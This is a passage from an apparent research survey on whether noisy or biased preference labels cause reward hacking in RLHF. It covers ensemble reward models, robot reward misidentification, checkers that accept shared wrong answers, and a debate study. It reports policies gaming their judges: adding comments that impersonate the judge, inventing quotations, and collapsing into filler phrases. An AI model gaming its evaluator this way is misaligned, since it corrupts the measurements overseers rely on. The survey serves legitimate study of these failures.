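Near-ties alone are unlikely to cause such failures. A Bradley-Terry labeler is wrong more often at a quality gap of 0.2 than at a gap of 2, but each error loses a tenth as much quality, so the average loss per label is 0.09 instead of 0.24. Wrong labels on near-ties can do serious harm only if the policy learns a preference from them, such as one for longer responses, that also favors much worse responses.

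The proposed remedy, POWER-DL, combines a new training objective with dynamic labels. The objective guards against overrated responses by giving more weight to well-covered ones. The dynamic labels protect underrated responses. During training, the method moves each label toward a "stationary" value, which shrinks the gradient on pairs with unreliable labels and keeps the policy closer to its starting point on those pairs.

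The full method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. It maintained or improved accuracy on grade-school mathematics, where DPO and SimPO sometimes caused large drops. The mathematics result is better evidence of real quality because it does not depend on an AI judge. But neither result shows that chance errors in the labels caused DPO's worse results, and these comparisons do not separate the effect of the dynamic labels from that of the new objective.

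### Label noise in reward model training

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of label noise under strong optimization. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth and labeled pairs of responses. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% of them flipped. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the small models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 samples.

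Over-optimization, another name for reward hacking, occurred with both sets of labels. Random error is therefore not necessary for it, but it made over-optimization harder to prevent. With correct labels, averaging the scores of five reward models was enough to prevent it in best-of-N selection. With 25% of labels wrong, averaging failed, but two more cautious rules worked. One took the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed:

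$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \text{mean of the five scores} - \lambda \times \text{their variance}$$

Ensembles improved the final true score over single reward models by up to about 30% when labels were correct and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Under PPO with noisy labels, avoiding over-optimization with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, a setting that greatly reduced quality. With the cautious ensembles, a penalty of only 0.01 was enough.

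The success of these rules supports the idea that optimization finds responses with accidentally high scores, since a response that one model overrates by accident is less likely to be overrated by all five. But all five models trained on the same labels, including the wrong ones, and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Comparing their scores could therefore reveal differences in how they generalized, but not a mistake they had all learned. If the labels had consistently favored long responses, all five models would probably have given long responses high scores.

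*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that adding 15% label noise lowered the true score for every algorithm tested. Slower learning could also explain that result.

### Noise and distracting features together

An earlier study of simulated robots tested the mix of noisy labels and shortcuts that Duan and colleagues blame for hacking. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted reward models to as many as 52,326 comparisons of robot behavior and then trained robots to maximize the learned reward. Even with correct labels, the robots did badly:

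| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was good, so it gave high rewards for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

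The team then added label errors. In one version, they drew the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made fewer than 3% of them wrong, mostly on close pairs. In the other, they flipped 10% of the labels at random. Both versions made the robots perform much worse, although the reward models still predicted new comparisons accurately.

Noise did more harm when the reward model's input included distracting features, such as joint angles that had no effect on the true reward. In the feeding task, Bradley-Terry noise moved the trained robot's behavior further from the behavior in the preference data. The measured distance rose from 4.7 to 13.2 with the distracting features, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

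Checking the reward model on its training distribution would have been misleading. On that distribution, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from correct labels, but it was further from the true reward in the situations that the robots reached after training.

These results are the best evidence that a few random errors, mostly on near-ties, can contribute to reward hacking. A small number of wrong labels may be enough to make the reward model give weight to an irrelevant feature, which the policy can then push to extremes. But the networks were tiny compared with language models, and the effect varied. On the reaching task with the largest dataset, noise slightly reduced the distance. The study doesn't report whether redrawing the random errors leads the robot to exploit a different feature.

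### Errors that repeat across prompts

Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) come closest to comparing isolated and systematic errors at the same error rate. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of rewarded responses were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, 16% of rewarded responses were wrong on average and accuracy was 84%.

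The difference arises because one network answers all 64 problems. If the checker wrongly accepts "37" on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, the rejections make the network less likely to give that answer on any problem. If the checker accepts it on all 64, training on each problem makes the answer more likely. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect. In preference training, a chance error on one near-tie resembles a wrong answer accepted on a single problem, while a bias toward length resembles a wrong answer accepted on all of them.

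The size of the effect was less certain. In the ten runs with a shared wrong answer, the final proportion of wrong responses ranged from 2% to 56%. At triple the learning rate, all ten runs amplified the shared answer, and at still higher rates even isolated errors grew.

Egashira's team found that the effect of systematic errors also depends on the kind of error. When their checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for correct checking, because the model learned to write code and make up the code's output. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, because the model could add the word and still do the arithmetic. By contrast, rejecting correct answers in a common format only delayed learning, since the model learned to avoid that format. A wrong label in a pairwise comparison makes both kinds of error,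 because it rewards the worse response and penalizes the better one.

Experimenters have also added known biases to AI judges. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies that exploited biases toward features such as self-praise did worse on tests of the trained task than policies trained without the added bias. Some of the exploiting policies declined little on Arena-Hard, possibly because its AI judge gave higher scores for the same features. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies exploited six of eight added biases after 68 to 478 training steps.

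### Reward hacking with an AI judge

The experiments above added errors on purpose, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge's own mistakes in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The Google DeepMind team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the share of favorable votes became the reward. The team had reference answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

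With this judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also correlated less with the correct ones, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect classification, around 0 for guessing). The policy had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%.

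In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted. If the solver's reward was r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge's reliability remained stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Training on the reference answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The comparison is confounded because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so weaker optimization could explain some of the delay in hacking. A second experiment, with a judge that could not reason before answering, is less open to this objection because it compared two forms of debate. The judge stayed more reliable when the solver could reply to the critic than when there was only a single critique.

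Debate also created new ways to hack the judge. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work.

Averaging eight votes should have removed much of the judge's random error, yet the policy found the same trick and used it almost everywhere, which points to a systematic weakness. However, the study did not vary label noise, and a correct answer and an incorrect one are not nearly tied. The result most relevant to preference labels is that the policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. The team attributes this to the judge preferring solutions for reasons other than correctness.

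### Rival causes

Distribution shift, the change in the policy's responses that Liu and colleagues describe, can cause hacking even when all the labels are correct, as it did with the robots. An AI judge can also become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. That test involved no training, so the stronger model had not learned to fool the judge.

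Too much optimization is another cause. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons when its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimization brings little benefit and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The formula fit experiments with both correct and Bradley-Terry labels, so in this setting noise did not change how the gain grows with data. A policy can therefore over-optimize even a reward model trained on perfect labels. Increasing the data tenfold, from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the limit on the gain by only about 11%.

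A judge may also reward responses that contain no solution. The survey describes a judge that accepted typical opening phrases as solutions, after which 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, half of the runs on one dataset collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Neither kind of output is close in quality to a correct solution, so these failures cannot come from near-ties.

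Finally, the rubric may measure the wrong qualities. In one study in the survey, a strong judge's error rate in applying its rubric did not grow, but judges who did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model's response on 78% of prompts. More accurate labels would not have helped, because the rubric itself was wrong.

### A decisive experiment

Several experiments have varied which pairs get wrong labels. Gao's team and Yu compared uniform errors with errors concentrated on near-ties, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines errors that depend on features of the options, including how similar they are. None of the experiments described here adds wrong labels only in late rounds.

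Testing whether noisy labels cause reward hacking requires a measure of quality that is independent of the labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a checker's verdicts alone cannot reveal whether it is accepting wrong answers. If the checker accepts 60% of responses and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all responses are correct. If it later accepts 80% and 40% of those are wrong, only 48% are correct, but the training record shows only the higher acceptance rate.

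Programming problems would suit the experiment. Each could have 100 hidden tests, with the share passed as the true quality and a difference of five tests or fewer as a near-tie. The experimenters would choose pairs so that the worse program had more comments in half of them, since comments don't affect the tests. They would then compare correct labels with two kinds of error:

| Labels | Wrong labels | Program with more comments wins |
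|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 50% |
| Random flips | 25% | 50% |
| Flips only in favor of comments | 25% | 75% |

The policy would train for six rounds, with wrong labels either in rounds 1 and 2 or in rounds 4 and 5. Both schedules would leave at least one round with correct labels afterward, so the experimenters could compare recovery after the same amount of further training. Late pairs also tend to be closer in quality, so further runs should put equal numbers of wrong labels on near-ties and on clear pairs within the same round. A reward model fitted to the training labels would supply the measured reward.

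Each condition would need several repeats, each with newly drawn label errors. If random errors only slow learning, the measured reward and the share of tests passed should rise together. If they create false high rewards, the measured reward should rise without a matching rise in the share of tests passed, but the policy should develop different faults in different repeats. If bias is the cause, the policy should write more comments in every repeat with biased labels and in none of the others. Comments are harmless, so true quality might stall rather than fall. Biasing the late labels toward a second feature that usually makes programs worse, such as special cases for the example inputs, would test whether biased late labels can lower true quality.
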